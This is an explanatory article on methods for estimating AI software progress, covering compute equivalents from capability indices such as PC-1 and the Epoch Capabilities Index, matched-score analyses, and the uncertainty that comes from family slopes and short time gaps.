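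The OPT figure is about 4,000 times the compute of the largest OPT model, which is too far beyond the family's range to take literally. But the other four figures all fall within the range of their families' models, and they still differ by a factor of more than four.

The last column shows the more serious difficulty. The lines have different slopes, so switching the reference family changes the ratio between two models' compute equivalents. If the slopes were equal, switching would multiply every equivalent by the same number and leave the ratios unchanged. A 0.2 lead on PC-1 corresponds to 2.4 times the compute in Llama 2 terms and 4.9 times in Falcon terms. Ruan and colleagues use Llama 2 because it was the most representative and widely used open family at the time, which is a sensible convention but doesn't make the Llama 2 figures the correct ones.

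### Do families differ only in efficiency?

Some of the variation in slopes probably comes from the benchmarks. The Pythia research models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, all score between 24% and 27% on MMLU, so that test adds almost nothing to the family's gain in PC-1 as compute increases. Pythia's slope is shallow partly because its models are too weak for some of the tests.

Sloth deals with this by placing ability inside the sigmoid, so a score that stays near the floor no longer implies that ability has stopped growing. Maia Polo and colleagues assume that a few underlying skills, such as reasoning and instruction following, explain the scores on 12 benchmarks. For each skill, all families share the same slopes, but each has its own starting level. A family's efficiency in a skill is therefore a single number that researchers can estimate from one model.

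Given only the smallest model from a family, Sloth often predicted the larger models' scores better than the alternatives did, including a compute curve with a separate starting level for each family. This is decent evidence that parallel lines are a useful approximation, but it doesn't prove that they are correct. When each family contains only a handful of models, a formula with few numbers to estimate can predict better than a more realistic one.

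*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to 285 models in 170 families and added 95% prediction intervals. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores of the held-out larger models. The intervals were especially wide for GPQA and for MuSR, the test of multi-step reasoning. Most of the width came from scatter in the scores, so more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the intervals much. The dataset averages fewer than two models per family, so it contains little direct evidence on whether slopes are the same across families.

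Both studies found that efficiency depends on the skill being measured. Cai and colleagues compared the base models in the Yi-1.5 family with their chat versions and found that the chat versions were clearly better at following instructions but otherwise much the same. How a developer divides compute between model size and training text also matters. Cai and colleagues found that common-sense ability depends more on model size and math ability more on the amount of training text. Maia Polo and colleagues, who group math with other kinds of reasoning, found that reasoning depends mainly on model size. This disagreement about math suggests that the skills depend partly on how each study defines them.

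*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) raises a different objection, that the main principal component (PC-1) is largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns's alternative, which models size and ability separately and allows for measurement error, predicted held-out tasks better. But PC-1 can't be only a measure of size in Ruan and colleagues' data, because their lines put Qwen1.5 4B at 0.24 and OPT 66B at −0.17, even though OPT 66B has over 16 times as many parameters and used slightly more compute.

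### Six ways to forecast a score

Someone forecasting the scores of models that don't exist yet may have only a release date or a guess about training compute to work from. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested how well each of these predicts benchmark scores. They either predicted the benchmark score directly or first predicted a general capability score and then converted it into a benchmark score. The capability score was either PC-1 or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. They therefore had six methods, since date and compute could each be used directly, through PC-1 or through Elo.

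The researchers applied each route to 38 models and the six benchmarks on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They fitted the curves to earlier models, predicted later ones, then repeated this with a longer stretch of history. They counted errors only for frontier models, those that no earlier model (or, for the compute routes, no model with less compute) had beaten. They also used scaled compute, which corrects for training small models unusually long. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

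| Starting from | Directly | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The best forecasts predicted PC-1 from release date, then the benchmark score from PC-1. Release date probably works well because it reflects both growing compute and better software, the two things that improve frontier models, while compute reflects only the first. For the same reason, a good forecast from dates doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

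Compute was a better guide than date in a separate test covering all the later models, not just the frontier. A sigmoid fitted to compute had a typical error of 10.2 points, compared with 14.6 for one fitted to date. Date is less useful here because developers release small models all the time, and these can be recent without being strong. The ranking of the six routes is also uncertain, since there are few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues used date and Elo, the second-best route, for their own forecasts of agent performance because almost all publicly available frontier models had an Elo rating but not necessarily the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1.

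### Reading a compute multiplier from HellaSwag

The simplest way to compare two families, which doesn't require components, is to pick a benchmark score that both reach and calculate the compute efficiency gain, also called a compute multiplier, at that score.

HellaSwag is convenient for this because even quite small models score well above the 25% floor. Ruan and colleagues list scores for many families, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard's standard procedure. Interpolating between neighboring models in five of those families gives the compute needed to score 70%:

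| Family | Released | Compute for 70% (FLOP) | Relative to OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo/J | 2021–22 | 2.6 × 10²² | 2.5 |
| OPT | 2022 | 1.0 × 10²² | 1 |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 9.0 × 10²² | 8.7 |
| Pythia | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²² | 2.0 |
| Qwen1.5 | 2024 | 5.1 × 10²² | 5.0 |

BLOOM needs almost nine times as much compute as OPT, which came out the same year. More surprisingly, Pythia needs twice as much compute as the older OPT, and Qwen1.5 needs five times as much. Taken at face value, the table implies that training methods got worse between 2022 and 2024.

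Different model families almost certainly weren't trained with the same recipe. Qwen1.5 4B scores 57% on MMLU, while OPT 66B, which used more compute, scores 27%. Alibaba trained the Qwen model on 600 tokens per parameter, whereas Meta trained OPT 13B on about 14. If common sense depends more on model size than on the amount of training text, as Cai and colleagues found, a small model trained for a long time will score low on HellaSwag for the compute it used. Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B fit this explanation. Llama 2 7B used twice as much compute and both models scored 78% on HellaSwag, but Llama 2 7B scored 44% on MMLU, compared with 36% for Llama 7B.

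BLOOM's poor result may have a different cause, since its training data covers many languages and HellaSwag is in English. OPT's multiplier over BLOOM at a score of 70% is also uncertain, because it is interpolated across the wide gap between BLOOM's 7 billion and 176 billion parameter models. At a score of 60%, the multiplier is only 4.6. Five families that differ in so many ways are too few to estimate a yearly rate of software progress or to tell which change in the recipe caused a given gap.

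Adding families from other sources would help only if they were tested the same way, because the testing procedure can change scores a lot, at least for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% when Pimpale and colleagues tested it with a simple set of tools. The best public system using that model scored 62%.

Even when two model families are tested identically, one may have been trained on more material resembling the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating, since a developer can include such material without using the actual test questions. On MMLU, newer models appeared to score higher than older ones for the same training compute, but both groups followed the same curve after the researchers adjusted for this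 preparation. The apparent multiplier in that case came from preparation for the test, which may do little for a model's other abilities.

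## Converting composite capability scores into compute equivalents

Composite scores depend less on any one benchmark than the HellaSwag multipliers did. They also allow comparisons over longer periods, because few individual tests are both easy enough for old models and hard enough for the newest ones.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, builds a composite score from existing benchmark results and uses it to estimate software progress. Its central estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The scores are fairly reliable, but the compute equivalents derived from them are much less so.

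### One scale for models and benchmarks

The method gives every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D. It assumes that the gap between them determines the score through a sigmoid:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α differs between benchmarks and controls how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. In item response theory, educational testers use nearly the same formula to compare students who took different exams. They normally apply it to individual questions, but the Rosetta Stone paper applies it to average scores on whole benchmarks because question-level results are often unavailable.

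The dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible combinations are missing. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have none in common. Suppose an old model scored 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scored 50% on a hard one, and a third model scored 80% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model's capability is 1.39 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1.39 below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 2.77 units apart. A model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty, so the new model is 2.77 units more capable than the old one.

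The researchers estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, leaving out models with three or fewer scores. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so any relationship between capability and compute comes from the benchmark results.

The formula doesn't fix the zero point or the size of a unit. The predicted scores stay the same if 5 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if these are all doubled and every slope is halved. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. Because the zero point is arbitrary, only the difference of 1.05 is meaningful, and it would be wrong to call GPT-5 66% more capable.

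The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same approach to regularly updated data. Epoch AI rescales the raw scores linearly so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts multiple-choice scores so that guessing earns zero, and raises scores on tests with known errors so that a perfect model would get 100%. It also uses each model's best result across settings such as thinking effort, so a high ECI can partly reflect heavy use of inference compute.

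Benchmarks of equal difficulty can provide very different information about models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI separates models near that difficulty more sharply, while WeirdML can distinguish models over a wider range.

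### The Bayesian revision

In November 2026, Epoch AI began estimating the index with a Bayesian model but kept the same basic sigmoid. Álvarez and Barry write in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026) that the change was meant to provide better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between AI models.

The original paper found one best-fitting set of values. Its error bars showed how far a model's capability could move before the overall fit became 5% worse, so they don't give the probability that the true value falls inside them. The new version produces thousands of plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. A model's ECI is its average capability across these sets, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of values. The share of sets in which one model scores higher than another gives the probability that the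 first is more capable, which is hard to judge from two overlapping intervals.

The revision allows noise to vary between benchmarks and assumes less noise near 0% and 100%. For inclusion, it requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, where the sigmoid is steep enough to be informative. The original paper required four scores of any size.

Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every plausible set of scores, so these two models show no uncertainty in the revised index. Any uncertainty about the distance between them appears in the other models' scores instead.

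Perfect scores cause a more awkward problem, because the new statistical model can't handle a score of exactly 100%. Epoch AI changes such scores to 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) objects that this choice affects the results. This is plausible because, under the sigmoid for a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9% puts an AI model 33 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with 22 points for 99%. A rounding rule shouldn't matter this much, although the AI model's other scores will usually reduce the effect.

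### From a capability score to compute

The ECI doesn't measure compute. To make the conversion, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes a straight line between capability and the natural logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k is the capability gained when compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A tenfold increase adds 2.3 times as much. The intercept b represents the quality of the training recipe, since a model with a higher b gets more capability from the same compute. As with the family lines for PC-1, rearranging gives the compute needed for a particular capability:

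F = exp((C − b) / k)

If b rises by Δb over a year and k stays the same, the compute needed for any fixed capability falls by this factor:

yearly compute efficiency gain = exp(Δb / k)

The arbitrary unit cancels out. If every capability score doubled, Δb and k would both double too, and the gain would be the same.

The paper estimates k and b separately. Models in one family share a recipe and have roughly the same b, so the slope of capability against log compute within the family gives k. The researchers average this slope across families and use it to calculate b = C − k × ln(F) for every model with a compute estimate. They then fit a line to b over time, using models that were at the frontier of capability when they came out. The main analysis leaves out distilled models because F doesn't include their teachers' compute.

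Only three families had enough data, and all three are from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Their average slope is 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the central estimate is exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. Using each family's slope separately gives a much less reassuring picture:

| Family used for the slope | k | Capability gained per tenfold compute | Yearly rise in b | Yearly compute efficiency gain (95% interval) |
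|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 5 (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 4 (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 20 (7–50) |

The three rows estimate the same industry-wide trend, so they would agree if the method were precise. The intervals are also too narrow, because they reflect the scatter of b over time but not the uncertainty in each family's slope. That uncertainty could be large, since no family has more than four models.

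LLaMA 3.1's slope is the outlier, and the researchers don't know why. Distillation of the smaller models would make them unusually good and flatten the slope, but they aren't aware of any distillation. The researchers trust this slope less than the others but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The slope affects the estimate of software progress twice. If extra compute adds little capability, better software must explain more of the observed improvement, so b has to rise faster. Each unit of b is then also equivalent to more compute.

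The estimate also depends on which models are used for the time trend. A model with an ordinary recipe can reach the capability frontier because its developer spent more on training. When the researchers instead followed the models with the highest b at each date, the central estimate rose from 6× to about 9× per year, with a range of 3× to 40×.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

The same slope can express the difference between any two models as a compute factor. For GPT-4 and GPT-5, the steps are:

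1. Subtract the capability scores: 2.65 − 1.60 = 1.05.
2. Divide by the slope: 1.05 / 0.168 = 6.25.
3. Raise e to that power: e^6.25 ≈ 520.

With GPT-4's recipe, a developer would therefore need about 520 times GPT-4's training compute to match GPT-5, assuming the line holds that far. This figure includes any increase in the training compute OpenAI used and the benefit of GPT-5's long written reasoning when it answers, so it isn't the compute efficiency gain between the two models.

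LLaMA 2's slope of 0.20 reduces the answer to 190, and LLaMA 3.1's slope of 0.12 raises it to 6,300. Smaller gaps in capability are much less sensitive to the slope:

| Compared with GPT-4 (1.60) | Gap in capability | Compute factor at k = 0.20 | At k = 0.168 | At k = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (1.77) | 0.17 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| o1, high setting (2.28) | 0.68 | 30 | 57 | 290 |
| GPT-5, high setting (2.65) | 1.05 | 190 | 520 | 6,300 |

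As with single-benchmark curves, the slope k is in the exponent. For GPT-5, the exponent is 5.25 at k = 0.20 and 8.75 at k = 0.12, a difference of 3.5, so the lower slope gives a compute equivalent e^3.5, or about 33, times larger. For GPT-4o, the exponents differ by less than 0.6, so the results differ by less than a factor of two. Compute equivalents are therefore reasonably useful for comparing neighboring models but very rough for models several years apart.

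Errors in the capability scores have a similar effect. Adding sparse data from before 2023 raised GPT-4's score to 1.62 and lowered GPT-5's to 2.61. These changes are small on the capability scale, but at the same slope they reduce the compute factor from 520 to about 360.

### Other estimates of the slope

The results depend heavily on k, so it would help to estimate it from more than a dozen or so Meta models. One of several alternatives the paper tries is including distilled models, which adds Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with a slope of 0.15. The average then falls slightly, to 0.163, and the yearly gain is about 5. This is some evidence that the central slope isn't peculiar to Meta, though distillation may have affected Qwen2.5's slope.

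Another option is to fit one line through every model with a compute estimate. This gives a steeper slope of 0.22 and a yearly gain of only 2.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 6.5). The slope is probably too steep, for the same reason as in other pooled fits, even though the larger sample makes it look precise.

The paper also uses a regression that estimates the effects of compute and release date together:

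C = k × ln(F) + b × (years since the earliest model)

Here b is the capability gained per year at fixed compute. The regression estimates b at 0.37 units and the yearly gain in compute efficiency at a factor of about 20, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40. These estimates imply a slope of about 0.12, close to LLaMA 3.1's and little more than half that of the single pooled line. The slope is lower than the pooled line's because the formula now includes release date, which accounts for much of the capability gain previously attributed to compute.

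The regression's date term may absorb some of the effect of compute, making software progress look faster than it was. Compute and date rise together in the data, so their effects are hard to separate. Compute estimates are also noisy, especially for closed models, while release dates are known exactly. Noise in an explanatory variable usually flattens its estimated slope.

The researchers prefer the family method for this reason. They use two rough checks: the regression and a direct comparison of models with similar capability, which gives a median of about 10× per year. The checks support the conclusion that software progress was substantial, but they don't narrow the range much.

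### An estimate from task length

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a different measure of capability, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

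Whitfill and colleagues start with a theory in which time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve as developers spend more compute on experiments. If time horizon and compute both grow at constant rates, the theory implies a straight line between their logarithms:

ln(time horizon) = constant + γ × ln(training compute)

Better algorithms raise the constant but leave γ the same. The researchers tested this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen2.5's time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope fitted all 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.91, but the lines leveled off somewhat at the top.

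One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text. Larger models had more parameters but no more data, which may have limited the benefit of the extra compute. When the researchers adjusted for this, R² rose to 0.95. However, the shared text probably doesn't explain Llama 3.1's low slope in the Rosetta Stone paper, because Meta also trained every size of Llama 2 on one body of text, and that family had the steepest slope.

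The adjusted value of γ is 0.454, which means that ten times as much compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The rate of software progress then follows from a subtraction:

growth in ln(algorithmic efficiency) = growth in ln(time horizon) / γ − growth in ln(training compute)

The first term on the right is the growth in effective compute needed to explain the longer time horizons. Subtracting the growth in actual compute leaves the contribution of software. This gives 1.265 a year, or a compute efficiency gain of about 3.5 times a year. The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37 times, which includes the Rosetta Stone paper's central estimate of 6.

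The estimate has the advantage of including gains from post-training, because METR tests finished models. But the slope again comes from only two model families, one of which is LLaMA 3.1.

A steeper slope doesn't seem to explain the lower central estimate. The Rosetta Stone paper finds that each unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about e^3.69, or 40. Dividing Whitfill and colleagues' slope of 0.454 by 3.69 gives a k of about 0.12, the same as LLaMA 3.1's. With that k, the Rosetta Stone method gives a gain of about 20× a year.

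The more likely explanation is that the two papers measured progress over different periods. The Rosetta Stone paper used models from 2023 onward and found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, equivalent to a doubling of the time horizon about every four months. If this faster rate replaced the seven-month doubling in Whitfill and colleagues' formula, with growth in training compute unchanged, the formula would also give a gain of more than 20 times a year. This rough calculation suggests that the agreement between 3.5 and 6 is partly luck, because the Rosetta Stone paper combines a steeper slope with faster progress, and the two differences mostly cancel out.

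### Can one number stand for capability?

The composite scores predict individual benchmark results fairly well. The average R² between predicted and actual results is 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 for those with more than 25.

But some of the errors are systematic. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its composite score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests identifying where a photograph was taken, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models worse. A developer that specializes in coding could therefore look more or less efficient depending on how many coding tests the index contains.

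*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single score with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. It finds that models have passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge and reasoning but still trail human experts on fluid intelligence. An average of the four scores would hide this difference. Each score could also have its own slope against compute, so a model would then have four compute equivalents.

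Different composites mostly rank models similarly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a study of demand for AI models, compares the ECI with an index based on other benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 models. This is good evidence that the ECI doesn't just reflect its choice of benchmarks. But a correlation of 0.95 leaves a typical disagreement of about 0.3 standard deviations, equivalent to roughly three months of frontier progress at the rate in that study. That disagreement is tolerable in a ranking, but it could easily change a compute estimate by a factor of two.

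Tuning models to particular benchmarks could cause an error of similar size. Rosetta Stone compared benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with benchmarks that none of them had reported. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the paper treats it as small, but at the central slope it is equivalent to doubling the training compute.

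Capability estimates also become less precise as models approach the maximum score on the available tests. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified model of the ECI to calculate the ECI implied by a single score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. A score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. Results on other benchmarks would reduce the uncertainty, but the newest models have the fewest tests that still challenge them.

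### Using old families to judge new models

Applying the Llama slope to ECI scores requires converting it from the Rosetta Stone paper's scale to ECI points. The paper scores two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and 1.97, and GPT-5 at 2.65. If those gaps correspond to the 20 ECI points between the anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the central estimate of the Llama slope is about 9 to 11 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute.

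Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5. By this conversion, matching that score with GPT-5's recipe would take between 130 and 400 times GPT-5's training compute. That estimate is hard to trust because the slope comes from Llama models released in 2023 and 2024, which were not reasoning models and were much less capable than Claude Fable 5.2.

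The compute figures also fall outside the range covered by the model families. The Rosetta Stone dataset includes models trained with around ten times the compute of the largest Llama 3.1 model. The plot of capability against log compute looks roughly straight, but it mixes recipes, so it can't show whether the line for a single recipe would stay straight at higher compute.

Some evidence suggests that returns to compute diminish at larger scales. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the relationship between compute and time horizon to curve, the fit improved slightly and the benefit of extra compute declined at larger scales. LLaMA 3.1, whose largest model used far more compute than any earlier Llama, also has the lowest slope of the three families. Two or three families are too few to establish that returns diminish, but if they do, matching the newest models with an old recipe would take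 even more compute than the straight line implies.

How straight the line is also depends on how the capability scale is built. Epoch AI intends a rise from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but the assumed shape of the benchmark curves determines which steps count as equal. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" also tests a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% in place of a sigmoid, and it fits the scores about equally well. The benchmark data therefore can't be used to tell which shape is right, and a scale that stretched out the top end would give newer families a steeper slope.

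Better methods could change the slope as well as the intercept. Suppose an old recipe has a slope of 0.15, a new one has a slope of 0.20, and they perform equally well at 10²³ FLOP. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the new recipe is 0.23 units ahead, and the old one would need 4.6 times as much compute to match it. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the lead is 0.46 units and the factor is about 22. A study of small models would miss most of this improvement. The Rosetta Stone paper did not have enough frontier models at different scales to test for this effect, so its estimate of sixfold a year assumes that the slope never changes.

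## Measuring how fast the compute needed for a fixed score falls

The sixfold estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* depends on a slope taken from three Llama families. A more direct approach, which doesn't need that slope, is to find models from different dates that score about the same and check how much less compute the later ones used.

### The matched-score method

The method has five steps:

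1. Choose a capability level, either a minimum score or a narrow band of scores.
2. List the models that reached it in order of release, with the training compute of each.
3. Keep the first model and, after that, only models that used less compute than every earlier one on the list.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date.
5. Convert the slope into a yearly factor. If the line falls by s orders of magnitude a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^s a year.

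Suppose the first model to reach some score used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nine months later another model matched it with 5 × 10²⁴, and nine months after that a third did so with 1 × 10²⁴. A line fitted to these three points on a log scale falls 0.87 orders of magnitude a year, so the compute needed falls about 7.4-fold a year, halving roughly every four months. A model that reached the score in month 12 with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would not change the line, because an earlier model had already used less.

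Because the method keeps only the record-low models, it tracks the most efficient developers and ignores typical ones. It also makes underestimates and overestimates of compute affect the fit differently. Underestimating a later model's compute by a factor of ten probably creates a false record and steepens the line, while overestimating it usually just drops the model from the fit. Overestimating the first model's compute, however, also steepens the line.

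### Scher's estimate

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, applied the method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The compute figures came from Epoch AI's database, with a few corrections, and the main analysis used only those that Epoch AI rates as confident or likely. The scores came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Scher repeated the fit for minimum scores from 5 to 60. The table's last column shows how much the result changes when Scher drops any one record-low model and refits the line.

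| Minimum score | Record-low models | Months covered | Yearly fall in compute | Range with one model left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 29 | 16× | 9–22× |
| 10 | 3 | 13 | 70× | 1.2× to 10 million× |
| 15 | 6 | 28 | 11× | 8–13× |
| 20 | 8 | 28 | 9× | 8–33× |
| 25 | 7 | 12 | 210× | 50–320× |
| 30 | 5 | 9 | 17× | 14–26× |
| 35 | 5 | 8 | 26× | 21–9,500× |
| 40 | 6 | 8 | 16× | 9–17,000× |
| 45 | 6 | 7 | 30,000× | 3,300–210,000× |
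| 50 | 2 | 1 | 2× | – |
| 55 | 2 | 2 | 11× | – |
| 60 | 2 | 2 | 6× | – |

The median of these results is a 16× fall per year in the compute needed, or a halving every 2.9 months. Scher's weighted average of the slopes is 57× a year, or a halving every two months, and is the source of the 60× in the title. Scher chose the weights by judgment and gave no weight to scores of 50 and above.

The median is the better summary because the 30,000× row greatly raises the weighted average, which would be about 25× without it. But the median also depends on which compute estimates are included. It falls to 13× with only the confident estimates and rises to 70× with all of them.

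Scher's own best guess, which also draws on other research, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, against 8.6 × 10²⁴ for the older model. If the two were equally capable, this elevenfold drop would mean that the training compute needed fell by about 47× a year. The newer model did better with its written reasoning switched on, but it also wrote about seven times as much text to complete the index's tests, so part of its advantage came from inference compute.

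### Objections and replies

The study drew some sharp criticism online. One critic suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 were driving the results, because many people think their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A trend line that starts from such a model drops steeply once a model of ordinary efficiency matches its score. When Scher reran the analysis without either model, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell to 44×. The critic withdrew the claim but said this was still a big change from dropping two data points.

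The critic complained more generally that a method is unreliable if its results range from almost no progress to factors in the billions. Scher agreed that no particular number deserves much confidence, but argued that even the lower results mostly exceed the 3× a year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for pretraining. The critic came to agree that 3× is probably too low for this kind of progress.

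Scher and the critic disagreed more about inference compute. Scher scored reasoning models at their highest effort setting but counted only training compute, which makes recent models look better. Scher argued that running costs are usually small compared with what is at stake, and gave the example of AI-developed software exploits that cost about $24 each. The critic replied that these costs matter for economically useful work. Both accepted that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data, which also makes progress look faster than it is.

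The early data are also sparse. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index, but it is the first model in the data for every minimum score from 5 to 20. Months earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo had passed the minimum score of 5, but Scher had no compute estimate for it. Starting the line from a model that far exceeds the minimum score exaggerates the later fall in compute, because the first model to barely reach that score probably used less. Artificial Analysis had also estimated some of the older scores without explaining how. Starting in July 2024 largely avoids those estimates and still gives a median of 17× and a weighted average of 71×, so the estimated scores probably aren't responsible for the fast rates.

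Scher and the critic made similar forecasts despite their disagreement. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher expected some model to reach 65 a year later with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold fall. The critic expected about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold fall, and thought that even this would overstate the underlying progress.

### How a few models produce absurd rates

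The 30,000× figure comes from six models released within seven months. The fitted line falls by a factor of roughly 300 over that period, which extrapolates to 30,000 over a full year. Grok 3 is the first model on the line. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 and had used perhaps a tenth of the compute. Scher points out that nobody improved training methods tenfold in that week. Removing Grok 3 doesn't fix the estimate, since the remaining models still give about 3,300× a year.

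With just two models, the arithmetic is easy to see:

yearly factor = (earlier compute / later compute)^(12 / months between releases)

GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. From this pair, the formula gives a fall of 5¹², or about 240 million times, a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the example as a warning. The fivefold gap may well be real, but it is between two companies' models released at nearly the same time. If the releases had been two years apart, the same gap would have implied a fall of only 2.2× a year.

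The exponent magnifies errors in the compute estimates in the same way. If the ratio between two models' compute is wrong by a factor of two, the yearly rate is wrong by a factor of four when the models are six months apart, but only by a factor of 1.4 when they are two years apart. Longer comparisons are therefore much more reliable, but few benchmarks allow them, and Epoch AI suggests paying more attention to the median across many lines than to any one line.

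### Two more comparisons

The rough check in the Rosetta Stone paper that gave a median of about 10× a year also used the matched-score method. The researchers sorted models into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide on their capability scale and fitted a line wherever a band had at least three record-low models. The ten bands gave these yearly falls in compute:

| Capability band | Yearly fall in compute |
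|---|---|
| 0.8–1.1 | 5× |
| 0.9–1.2 | 3× |
| 1.2–1.5 | 400× |
| 1.3–1.6 | 300× |
| 1.4–1.7 | 10× |
| 1.7–2.0 | 40× |
| 1.8–2.1 | 20× |
| 1.9–2.2 | 10× |
| 2.0–2.3 | 2× |
| 2.1–2.4 | 2× |

The bands overlap, so the same few models can affect several rows, and the rows amount to fewer than ten independent estimates. Each band also spans 0.3 units of capability, which is equivalent to a sixfold difference in compute at the paper's central Llama slope. A later model at the bottom of a band could therefore use a sixth of the compute of an earlier model at the top without any improvement in method.

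The researchers also compared the capability of models trained with similar amounts of compute. Capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. At the same Llama slope, 0.4 units a year is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 11×, close to the 10× from the bands. The researchers still slightly prefer their main estimate, but Scher objects that its slope comes from only 12 models.

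Epoch AI compared models released much further apart, which reduces the short-gap problem. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scored far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI converted the score difference into a difference in compute, using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. It estimated that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year, which compounds to a factor of about 30 to 3,000 over five years.

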